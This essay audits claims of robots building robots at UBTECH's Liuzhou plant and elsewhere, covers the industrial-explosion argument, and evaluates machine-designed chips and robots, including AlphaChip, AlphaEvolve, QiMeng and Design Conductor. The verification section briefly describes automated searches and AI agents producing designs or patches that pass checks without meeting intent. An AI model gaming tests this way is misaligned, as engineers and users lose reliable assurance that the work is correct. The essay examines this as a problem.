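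## Auditing a factory where robots build robots

The robots that have assembled copies of themselves in laboratories are simple, and people handed them every module. Factories make thousands of far more capable robots, and some factory owners now advertise that robots build them. The best-known example is the plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026.

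"Robots building robots" would be true of a plant where one robot carries one box of screws to the people doing everything else. An audit needs more detail:

1. Which operations do robots carry out?
2. What share of the labour hours is that?
3. Which parts arrive finished?
4. Who sets up, maintains and repairs the line?
5. Is the stated output planned or achieved?

Companies like to answer the first question and seldom answer the second.

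### Who does what at Liuzhou

The plant makes two families of robots, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) describes the work in most detail. Cruzr robots take boxes off pallets, stack them, load parts and carry them around, and they can handle a box that has shifted. So the factory's robots do help to make more robots, mainly by doing its warehouse work.

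Final assembly uses driverless carts, rotating worktables, power-assisted lifting devices and robot arms built to work beside people. The lifting devices normally take a part's weight while a person guides it, which suggests that people still fit the heavy parts. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) also describes the robots as working alongside human staff. According to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, special-purpose machines, robot arms and people still do much of the precision assembly.

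The share of the labour done by machines is hard to estimate from these descriptions. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds. UBTECH's tightening system supplies the screws, sets the torque and records the result, but 张 and 刘 don't say whether a machine or a person drives them. If people drove them at five seconds a screw, each robot would take 2.8 hours, and a line that finished a robot every ten minutes would need 17 people just for the screws. If machines did it, the line might need one or two people to watch them.

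UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own, as MixNews points out. None of these accounts mentions who maintains the line.

A redesigned product can also reduce human labour even if the robots on the line haven't improved. In late November UBTECH presented the Walker S3, which has half as many screws as its predecessor and 66% fewer cable connections. According to *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026), the company claims that designing it to car-industry standards made assembly 40% less complex and that quick-release arms and tools cut repair time by 76%. A fair test of whether robots are taking over the work would compare human hours on the same model before and after.

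### What "one every ten minutes" means

UBTECH plans to make more than 10,000 robots a year at Liuzhou, one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so the two figures are consistent if the plant runs one shift a day.

Soha's *Trung Quốc mở siêu nhà máy 10.000 robot/năm* calculates that the same line could make more than 52,000 robots a year if it never stopped. It attributes the gap between that figure and 10,000 to model changes, maintenance, missing parts, testing and the time needed to increase production. Those could explain some of the gap, but running only one eight-hour shift a day would explain nearly all of it. A factory that needed no people would have little reason to stop after eight hours unless it ran short of parts or orders.

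The ten minutes is a takt time, the interval between finished products. It says nothing about labour per robot, which also depends on how many people work on the line:

labour hours per robot = people on the line × takt time in hours

If a factory finishes a robot every ten minutes, each robot takes 2 hours of human labour with 12 people working there and 50 hours with 300. The company could advertise the same ten-minute takt in both cases. During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run plant near Detroit finished a bomber about once an hour at its peak, but tens of thousands of people worked there, so each bomber took thousands of hours of labour.

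The takt time also doesn't measure how long a robot spends in the factory. Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* reports that each one is tested for more than four hours. To finish one every ten minutes, the plant has to test at least 24 at once.

### Planned and achieved output

UBTECH's earlier capacity figures were much higher than its sales. At the end of 2025, it claimed the capacity to build more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year. It had sold 1,079 that year, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reported sales of 921 in the first half of 2026, about 31% of what the claimed capacity would have produced in six months. Some robots may have been finished but unsold, so sales are only a rough guide to how busy the factories were.

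Three days after the opening, UBTECH posted that it had gone "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in less than nine months, as quoted in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes*. The 1,000 is close to what the company sold in 2025, while the 10,000 is the planned capacity of a plant that had just opened.

Gasgoo gives a much larger figure for UBTECH's total humanoid sales in the first half, 16,123, but that includes small robots for education and entertainment. UBTECH's revenue from the 15,202 smaller humanoids works out to about 2,150 yuan ($310) each. The full-size ones brought in about 641,000 yuan ($92,000) each, including services.

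At the end of November, the figure of 10,000 was still a goal. United Daily News' *陸人形機器人加速商業落地* (2026) reported that UBTECH planned to make and deliver at least that many industrial robots over 2026 and 2027. With 921 in the first half of 2026, reaching that total would take about 500 a month for the next 18 months, more than three times the first-half rate. The most useful number from Liuzhou would be how many robots passed their tests in an ordinary month.

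Other companies have already made humanoids in large numbers. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, had built 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. Worldwide shipments reached about 19,100 in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, TechNode (2026) reports. (The counts vary. TechNode gives AgiBot 8,400 of these, while AgiBot claims 9,700.)

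Shipments therefore grew 3.7-fold in a year, doubling about every six months. Some forecasts predict the same growth rate for robots that copy themselves, but these robots were made in factories that depend on people, so rapid growth in the number of robots is not evidence that robots are building them.

### Other robot factories

The Chinese carmaker XPeng started a production line for its IRON humanoid robot four days before the Liuzhou opening. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's claim that it has automated more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes. The percentage is a share of the processes XPeng considers core, so the other processes could still take most of the labour hours.

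XPeng's plans for the robots don't include building other robots. XPeng's *IRON, the World's First Advanced General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* says they will start in the company's own stores and campuses, where Xinhua expects them to greet customers, guide visitors, inspect things and handle small items. The September launch showed that the line could finish a robot, which then walked off by itself. According to United Daily News, the first production robots were due in some XPeng stores in early 2027, with a launch for outside customers the following quarter.

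A plant in Foshan, also in southern China, opened in March 2026 with the same planned capacity as Liuzhou, 10,000 robots a year, but a takt of 30 minutes. It would have to run for 5,000 hours a year to reach that capacity, three times as long as Liuzhou, so Liuzhou's shorter takt doesn't mean more robots. Wolfenstein (2026), in *The robot factory in Foshan*, writes that state media promoted the plant as free of people, but that workers wire the sensitive electronics, adjust workstations and clamp finished robots into test rigs by hand. The source is a marketing consultant's blog, which is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because loose cables bend differently each time and are hard for robots to handle.

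The American company Figure has described the goal more openly. In March 2025 it announced BotQ, a factory whose first line would, like the Liuzhou plant, have a stated capacity, in this case up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Figure said its own robots would help with assembly and carry materials between stations.

Foxconn's trial of humanoid robots in Houston is small, but it is directly relevant to the argument about computing because the factory makes AI servers for NVIDIA. When Reuters reported the plan in June 2025, Foxconn had been training robots to pick up and place objects, insert cables and do assembly work. If the trial succeeds, robots will help build the computers that train robots, though the chips inside the servers will still come from elsewhere.

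The oldest and most impressive example is the Japanese company FANUC, which has used robots to build industrial robot arms since the early 2000s, in a factory that could run with the lights off. Press reports from 2003 said the factory made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. At that rate it would make about 18,000 robots a year if it never closed, which is more than UBTECH plans for Liuzhou. By 2023 FANUC had made a million robots.

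Using robots to build robots did not make their numbers grow explosively. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories worldwide had about 750,000 industrial robots in 2000 and 4.7 million in 2024, a doubling roughly every nine years. FANUC's robots did a fixed set of jobs very well in a factory designed around them. People still designed the robots, set up production and supplied parts, and customers decided how many to buy.

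### How much work a humanoid does

Humanoid robots are meant to do jobs that fixed machines can't, but so far they are slow. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Such admissions are more believable than most company figures, because a company has no reason to make its product look worse. UBTECH aims to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027.

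Efficiency at half the human level describes only jobs the robots can already do, so it doesn't mean that two robots can replace any one worker. Adding robots doesn't help with a job that a robot can't do at all.

Reliability matters as well as speed. UBTECH reports a 75% success rate in laboratory tests of loading and unloading parts. If a person had to step in after each failure, a robot making 400 such moves in a shift would need help 100 times. These tests may be harder than the box handling at Liuzhou, so the success rate there may differ. Soha notes that UBTECH has published no customer-confirmed figures for uptime, human intervention or maintenance cost.

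The best-documented factory job is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, a Figure 02 robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. Figure reported that the robot ran for 1,250 hours and handled over 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. That is useful work at a realistic pace, but the robot did a single task and ran at a rate of only 1,500 hours a year.

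Most other deployments are earlier-stage trials. MERICS describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as limited to pilots and concept tests. Airbus, which agreed to buy Walker S2 robots, calls its project "early concept testing". Several of the largest orders UBTECH announced in 2025 were for centres where people operate robots to record training data, so a robot counted as sold may not be doing factory work.

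### The parts that arrive finished

The audit so far has covered only the factory itself, but most of the labour that goes into a robot is probably done elsewhere, in the plants that make the components and in the mines and mills that supply those plants. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain, unless the company gave up its cost advantage.

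UBTECH says that more than 93% of the Walker S3's supply chain is Chinese. That figure measures dependence on other countries, so a finished motor bought from a Chinese supplier counts toward the 93%. Closure is the share of a copy's needs that the machines supply themselves, and it could be close to zero even for a robot made entirely in one country.

Four kinds of product are especially hard to bring inside the gate.

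Chips are the clearest case. The Walker S3's computer performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second, the same figure NVIDIA gives for its Jetson Thor robot computer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the main processor is in the other 7%. XPeng designs its own processors, but designing chips in-house is much easier than manufacturing them there. Chips and robots do form a small loop, since Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2 robots for its chip plants and UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots.

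Compact electric motors rely on strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes about 90% of these magnets. After China restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the lack of magnets was affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid, a problem that more robots on the assembly line would not have solved.

Bearings and the gears in robot joints need surfaces accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. Specialist companies grind these parts on machine tools, which other companies build. FANUC comes closest to covering this part of the supply chain itself because it makes its own motors, control systems and some machine tools, but it still buys chips and many other components.

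Suppose, for illustration, that a robot takes 2,000 hours of labour from mine to finished product, of which final assembly takes 50. A factory that completely automated assembly would remove only 2.5% of the labour, even though it could truthfully advertise that its robots were assembled without human workers.

### How fast robots could multiply

The same invented figure shows what would happen if robots took over the rest. Assume that each robot works 6,000 hours a year at half human speed, so it does as much as a person would in 3,000 hours. Then

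copies per robot per year = (6,000 × 0.5) / 2,000 = 1.5

If the new robots start work at the end of each year, the population multiplies by 2.5 each year and doubles about every nine months. If each robot starts as soon as it is finished, the doubling time falls to about five and a half months. If a third of the robots wore out each year, the nine-month doubling time would lengthen to about eleven months.

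The 2,000 hours is a reasonable guess. Soha reports that UBTECH wants to make a humanoid for less than $20,000 by 2030. If all of that eventually went to labour at $10 an hour, it would pay for 2,000 hours. In the example, these hours also have to include a share of the work of building factories, mines and power stations, since those would have to double along with the robots.

The 6,000 hours is much more optimistic than the 1,500 hours a year that Figure's robot managed at BMW. At that rate, each robot would make 0.375 copies a year, and the population would double in a little over two years.

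But the calculation holds only if robots do all the work. The table shows the results when people do some of it, assuming that each person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Share of the work robots do | Human hours per new robot | People needed to make 10,000 robots a year | People needed to make 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 10% | 1,800 | 9,000 | 9 million |
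| 90% | 200 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 99% | 20 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If robots did a tenth of the work of building robots, one robot could do the robots' share of the work on 15 new ones each year, so the number of robots would hardly limit growth. Growth would depend on hiring people, and doubling output would take twice as many workers, as in an ordinary industry.

At 99%, by contrast, 100,000 people would be enough even when output reaches 10 million robots a year. Getting there from 10,000 a year takes about ten doublings, or seven and a half years at nine months each. Robots therefore have to do nearly all the work across the whole supply chain, but not literally all of it, for their numbers to grow very quickly for some years.

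### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect this to happen. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue for it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and Carl Shulman had been making a similar argument in interviews since 2023.

Economies can build more machines quickly, but they can't quickly raise more workers. In a standard economic model, output is proportional to *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7, where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings and *L* is the amount of labour. Doubling *K* alone raises output by only 23%, because there are too few people to run the extra machines. If robots can do all the labour, *L* can double as well, which doubles output. The economy can then put the extra output into more robots and factories, and its growth rate depends on how long the whole system takes to build a copy of itself.

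Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who become more productive because they have expert guidance at every step. In the second, robots replace those workers, and with roughly today's physical technology, the factories, robots and power supplies reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third, much smaller machines might multiply even faster, as insects and bacteria do.

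Shulman compares robots with cars to show that the scale is possible. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as about 2.3 billion 59-kilogram Walker S3 robots. Carmakers also switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The comparison is good evidence that the world has enough steel and general factory capacity. It is weaker evidence that the world could make enough parts, since a humanoid needs dozens of precise motorised joints and a car needs very few.

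The main objection comes from economics. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential work that is hard to improve limits growth, however good everything else becomes. Their argument applies the reasoning of Amdahl's law to an economy. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made a related case in *Why Transformative AI Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve* (2023), citing slow progress in robotics among other obstacles.

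Davidson and Hadshar can accept the economics, since the explosion they describe begins only once robots can do the remaining work. The disagreement is about how long it will take to automate the last few percent of that work. Someone who expects AI to solve dexterity soon after it solves software will find their argument strong. The evidence so far favours more caution. Robots still often fail at tasks that people find easy, and although FANUC automated much of its robot production twenty years ago, nobody has automated the rest of the production chain.

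Sceptics also point to weak demand, which mostly reflects the limits of what robots can do today. Soha argues that finding useful work for 10,000 robots a year may be harder than making them. That is a serious problem for UBTECH now, but it wouldn't stop an industrial explosion if robots became as capable as the argument assumes. A $20,000 robot that did 3,000 hours' worth of any $10-an-hour job each year would pay for itself in eight months, before the cost of electricity and repairs.

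Construction time is a harder problem. A new chip plant commonly takes about three years to build. If the robot population doubled every nine months, it would double four times in that period, so builders would have to start work on fifteen new plants for every existing one to keep up. At first, robots could use chips that would otherwise go into other products. Phone makers alone buy more than a billion main processors a year, so this would allow several years of fast growth before robots needed many new chip plants. After that, they could multiply only as fast as people or robots could build the plants.

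## Judging claims that machines design chips and robots

The robots assembled at Liuzhou and the chips inside them all follow designs that engineers worked out beforehand. Even a factory with no workers would keep making the same model until somebody designed a better one. Computers do much of the design work, but a lot of it is filling in details after people have made the main decisions, so claims of machine design need checking too.

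### Six stages of design

Most products go through the same stages:

1. **Set the specification.** Decide what the product must do, and within what limits.
2. **Choose the architecture.** Decide on the main parts and how they work together.
3. **Work out the details.** Design each part.
4. **Verify.** Check, usually by simulation, that the design meets the specification.
5. **Prepare for manufacture.** Turn the design into instructions that a factory can follow.
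6. **Test the product.** Measure what the factory made.

We can judge a claim that a machine designed a chip or robot by finding out which stages the machine did and who could reject the result. For example, a kitchen-planning program can arrange the cupboards in seconds once a customer types in the size of the room and asks for the dishwasher under the window. But the customer set the specification, and a fitter who finds a pipe behind the wall can send the plan back. Anyone who can reject the plan helps decide the design, even without drawing any of it.

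### How a specification becomes a chip

Once engineers have chosen a chip's architecture, they describe its circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code but describes circuits that all work at the same time. Synthesis software translates the description into a list of logic gates and their connections. Placement software gives each gate a position, and routing software draws the wires. Timing software then checks that every signal arrives before the next tick of the clock. The result is a layout, a file of the shapes on each layer of the chip. Engineers send this file to the factory, a step called "tape-out".

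Little of this automation is new. Programs placed components and drew wires well before 1990, and commercial synthesis software dates from the 1980s. Nobody could position the 80 billion transistors of an H100 by hand. People still wrote the specification, chose the architecture, wrote most of the circuit description and decided when a design was ready.

That remaining work is expensive. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the chip-design start-up Verkor, estimates that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending. If verification also took half the time, then by Amdahl's law, fully automating everything else could at most double the speed.

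### AlphaChip plays a placement game

Google's AlphaChip automates one step of chip layout, the placement of large ready-made blocks called macros, many of them memories. The positions of the macros largely determine how long the wires are, and long wires slow a chip down and use more power.

In the journal *Nature* in 2021, Google researchers treated placement as a game. The board is a grid laid over the chip, and on each turn the program puts one macro on a square. When all the macros are down, another program arranges clusters of the smaller components around them. The software then scores the layout. With the usual weights, the score is

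cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower cost. The reward comes only after the last move, so the program needs many attempts to learn which moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies this as a weakness. Google addresses it by first training the program on other blocks, a step called pre-training.

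The 2021 paper claimed that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area. Google then used AlphaChip layouts in its own AI chips, the TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the Trillium chip.

AlphaChip arranged blocks that people had designed, and Google's TPU engineers could refuse its layouts. Goldie and her co-authors, who developed AlphaChip, write that winning those engineers' trust took a long time, even after the program was beating human experts on the measurements. The deployments are therefore better evidence than a laboratory score.

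### The dispute over AlphaChip

The criticism began inside Google, where a second team reported in 2022 that simulated annealing, a method from 1983, gave better results. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the run goes on. Google declined to publish the study. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

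Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, then tried to reproduce AlphaChip's results and reached a similar conclusion in 2023. One of them, Andrew Kahng, had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and praised it in a commentary there. In September 2023 the journal added a warning note to the paper and withdrew the commentary because Kahng had changed his assessment (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). In *The False Dawn* (2023), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined the two critical studies and concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

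Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run their method properly. They said it had skipped pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. It had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested on old manufacturing technologies. They also said Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote one of the two studies he was assessing, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. By their account, *Nature*'s investigation ended entirely in their favour, and the journal removed its note in September 2024. Markov answered that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

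The San Diego team then repeated the work with most of these objections in mind and reported it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They started from the pre-trained model that Google had released, doubled the recommended amount of training, ran 256 processes to collect training data and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. A journal accepted a revised version of the paper in December 2025.

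Across nine test cases, simulated annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own scoring measure in six and produced shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. For one processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours (counting each GPU as ten CPUs), simulated annealing used about 900, and the commercial program used fewer than three.

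Cheng and colleagues also checked whether a better cost score leads to a better chip. For 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, they compared the score with measurements made after full routing. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation. Of two of these layouts picked at random, the one with the better score has shorter wires about 70% of the time, but better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time. All 30 layouts already scored well, so the score may still be good at separating poor layouts from decent ones, but it is a weak guide to the final improvements that a long search is meant to find.

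Both sides have a stake in the comparison, since Kahng also helped to create one of the older methods in it. Google's deployments are strong evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for commercial chips, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives, because Google hasn't published the comparison on its own blocks. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal test in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties, but say that software licences prevent them from publishing such comparisons. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmark results and didn't get them. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case on whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives.

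Software places macros well whichever side is right, because simulated annealing and Cadence's tool are also programs. The outcome therefore has limited bearing on the claim that machines design chips, but none of these programs decides what the chip should do.

### AlphaEvolve's improvements

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the details of circuits and programs. A language model rewrites a piece of code, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the model then rewrites the best versions again. A programmer has to supply the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

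AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit that Google had already optimised heavily, removing bits that the circuit didn't need. TPU designers checked the change and accepted it for a coming chip. However, DeepMind acknowledges in its paper that the synthesis software found the same saving later in the process, so this improvement would have happened without AlphaEvolve. The example still shows that a language model can improve an expert's circuit.

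AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. The two figures imply that the 23% speedup applied to code that had taken up only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is still worth a lot on a very expensive training run.

### Processors designed by machines

Two projects have gone much further and produced whole processors.

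The first is QiMeng, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2023 its researchers reported that their software had generated the design of a processor with about 4 million logic gates in under five hours, working from examples of inputs and correct outputs. A factory made the chip in 65-nanometre technology, and it ran Linux about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, from 1991. A second processor can carry out several instructions at once, and the team compares its performance to that of the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor design from 2012.

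Learning from examples removes the need to write a circuit description, but people still chose the instruction set, the list of commands that the processor must carry out. The examples of correct outputs also acted as a very detailed specification. *QiMeng* (2025) sets out a plan for later versions, with the goal of a final phase in which the system improves itself in a cycle.

The second project is Verkor's Design Conductor, a system of AI agents that starts from ordinary language. In December 2025 the company gave it a 219-word document and got back the layout of a small processor 12 hours later. The agents first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote the Verilog code and a test for each part. They compared the whole processor's behaviour with that of a trusted simulator that people had written. When the processor wrote the wrong value after a jump in one test program, the agents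 traced the error to instructions that the processor had fetched before the jump and failed to discard. Once the tests passed, the agents used free layout software and kept changing the circuit to make it faster.

The 219 words specified the instruction set, a five-step pipeline, a target speed of 1.6 GHz and the tools to use. The agents decided how to handle branches in a program and how to build the multiplier. They developed several versions all the way to a layout to see which was fastest.

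The best version reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target. Its score on CoreMark, a small standard test of processor speed, was close to that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip that Verkor dates to 2011. The comparison makes Verkor's processor look better than it is, because the Celeron is a complete product and Verkor's processor has no circuits for division or for numbers with a fractional part. Verkor's processor occupies 0.0028 square millimetres, not counting the fast memories it needs, so about 290,000 copies would fit in the area of an H100.

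Nobody manufactured the processor, as *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* notes. Its layout uses a 7-nanometre technology that universities created for research, so a factory couldn't make the chip without more work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the agent's 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months of commercial design, but the commercial figure is for far more complicated chips and includes packaging and verifying that the design is ready for fabrication.

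Some engineers also objected that open-source processors of the same type were probably in the AI models' training data. The objection is reasonable, because the five-step pipeline is a textbook design. Verkor calls the objection specious, but the company's next project is a better answer. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an accelerator for TurboQuant, a recent Google method for compressing the memory that language models use while running. Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. The agents produced a circuit with 5,129 arithmetic units in about 80 hours.

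People gave a looser description of this design, and the agents wrote the detailed specification. People still suggested where the circuit should sit, chose the number formats, set the clock speed at 125 MHz, and told the agents to leave out all error handling, which a commercial product would need. The agents laid the circuit out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and tested it in simulation. The area given for a purpose-built version is only an estimate.

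Progress between the two versions was nevertheless fast. The first version had trouble choosing an architecture. Five months later, the second version used newer AI models and could do much of that work. Verkor reports that human review is now the main bottleneck.

Other projects deliberately keep people involved. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), engineers guided an agent through debugging and synthesis. In 2023, researchers at New York University designed a simple 8-bit processor in conversation with ChatGPT. It was far less capable than Verkor's, but it was manufactured.

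### What the companies promise

Companies with something to sell have the largest ambitions. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design better chips that then run better AI. Early in 2026, investors reportedly valued it at $4 billion. That valuation reflects investors' hopes, but confirming a claim about chip design requires a chip that outsiders can test.

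The established design-software companies have customers. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had used its AI tool DSO.ai in 100 commercial tape-outs, with up to 25% lower power. The 25% is the best case, and the tool belongs to the fifth stage because it searches for good settings for the layout software. Newer products cover more stages. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites Cadence's announcement of a "super agent" for chip design and verification, and Siemens's announcement of AI agents for its verification software. The useful figure from any of these companies would be the engineering hours spent on two comparable chips, one designed with the tool and one without.

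NVIDIA uses AI throughout its design work, but its chief scientist, Bill Dally, called designing a GPU from a prompt a distant goal, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

### Robots that came out of a search

Automatic robot design has a longer record of finished machines, because a simple robot is much cheaper to build than a chip.

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack at Brandeis University described robots that a computer had evolved from bars, motors and artificial neurons. The program started with 200 designs and simulated how far each one moved. It copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this for hundreds of generations. A 3D printer then made the bodies, joints included, and people snapped in the motors. The robots crawled in ways that nobody had planned, but Lipson and Pollack had supplied the building blocks and the goal of moving as far as possible.

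*Efficient automatic design of robots*, a 2023 paper by David Matthews and colleagues, describes a program that designed a walking robot in ten attempts, which took 26 seconds on an ordinary computer. Most trials are wasted when changes are random, so the team used a simulator that calculates how a small change to any part of the body would affect the distance travelled. The program could then improve the whole body at once, and it turned a block that couldn't walk into a three-legged robot that could. The researchers cast the design in silicone, and it walked at about half its body length per second when they pumped air in and out of it.

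The 26 seconds include the search but not the time needed to make the mould, cast the body and connect the pump. The robot also has no battery, sensors or computer. Designing a humanoid involves fitting all of those around dozens of joints, as well as choosing the body's shape.

Newer systems use generative AI to propose designs. *Text2Robot*, by researchers at Duke University, turns a written description into a printable four-legged robot within a day. One model creates the body shape, and a search then improves the body and its movements together, using standard motors and electronics. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a generative model, similar to those that make images, to reshape the links of a small jumping robot. The built version jumped 41% higher than the researchers' own design. People had drawn the original robot and marked the parts that the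 model could change.

Language models have so far contributed to robot design mostly in simulation. In *LASeR* (2025), a model uses the scores of earlier proposals to propose new soft robots made of small cubes. Another 2025 study, *Large Language Models as Natural Selector for Embodied Soft Robot Design*, tested whether models could pick the better of two robots for a task. The models showed promise but struggled when the two designs performed similarly. Improving an already good robot requires such close comparisons.

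### The gap between the simulation and the machine

Lipson and Pollack built three of their robots. One travelled almost as far as the simulation had predicted, but the other two travelled less than half the predicted distance, partly because their limbs slipped on the floor. Simulators simplify friction, bending and the delay before a motor responds, so every prediction has some error.

A search makes that error worse because it picks out the designs whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose many robots would all actually walk at 10 centimetres a second, and the simulator's predictions are typically off by 1 centimetre a second in either direction. The fastest of 10 designs in simulation will appear to walk at about 11.5 centimetres a second, and the fastest of 1,000 at about 13.2. All of the apparent improvement is simulator error, and a faster computer would increase that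 error by testing more designs.

Engineers reduce the gap between simulation and reality by simulating each design with many values of friction and weight, so that it can't depend on one wrong value. They also build a few of the designs, measure them and correct the simulator. The second method works better but adds back some of the construction time that simulation saved.

### Why verification is the hard stage

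The same thing happens wherever a program searches for designs that pass a check. The program selects designs using only the check, so it can accept one that passes but doesn't do what the engineers intended. The same problem in software produces wrong patches that pass every test.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex reported an experiment in which a program evolved real electronic circuits by switching connections between transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and the program scored each circuit on its output. One circuit produced a good output by working as a radio. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A better simulator wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had tested physical hardware. They needed to check that the circuit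 produced the signal by itself, for example by testing it in a shielded box.

Krishna and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem with Verkor's first processor. One line of the 219 words limited the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Without it, the agents sometimes produced a processor that gave correct answers but handled branches much more slowly. An experienced engineer would know without being told that this was unacceptable.

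Writing a complete specification is difficult, and so is checking a design against it, because nobody can test every case. For a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, Design Conductor 2.0 generated 918,000 tests. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, so the tests covered roughly one pair in 20 trillion. Testing every pair would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

Rare faults in chips can be very expensive. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to about one random division in nine billion, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. A set of 918,000 random tests would have had about a 0.01% chance of catching the fault. Tests aimed at likely trouble spots are more likely to catch such faults, and Design Conductor's tests included some. A chip company has to make new chips to correct a fault, rather than sending out an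 update as a software company can. Verkor estimates that the masks used to print a leading-edge design cost more than $30 million.

Chip makers have better methods for some of this work. They can prove mathematically that an arithmetic circuit gives the right answer for every input, and machines are good at the tedious parts of these proofs. They can also run a design on FPGAs, which is far faster than simulating it. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) uses this method on processors designed by agents. An optimist can reasonably expect AI to make verification much cheaper. But a proof shows only that a design matches its specification, and a design can do that without being what its makers wanted, as the radio at Sussex did.

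The table shows who did each stage. "Both" means people made some of the main choices and the machine made others. People set the goal in every case.

| Case | Architecture | Details | Verification | Preparation for manufacture | Test of the built product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | People | People | People, with software | Machine placed some of the macros | People |
| AlphaEvolve's circuit change | People | Machine changed one circuit | Both | People, with software | Not reported |
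| QiMeng's first processor | Machine | Machine | Both | People, with software | People |
| Design Conductor's processor | Both | Machine | Machine, against a simulator people wrote | Machine, for a research technology | Not built |
| Design Conductor 2.0's accelerator | Both | Machine | Machine, against software people wrote | Machine, for an FPGA | Simulation only |
| Lipson and Pollack's crawlers | Machine | Machine | Machine, in simulation | Machine | People |
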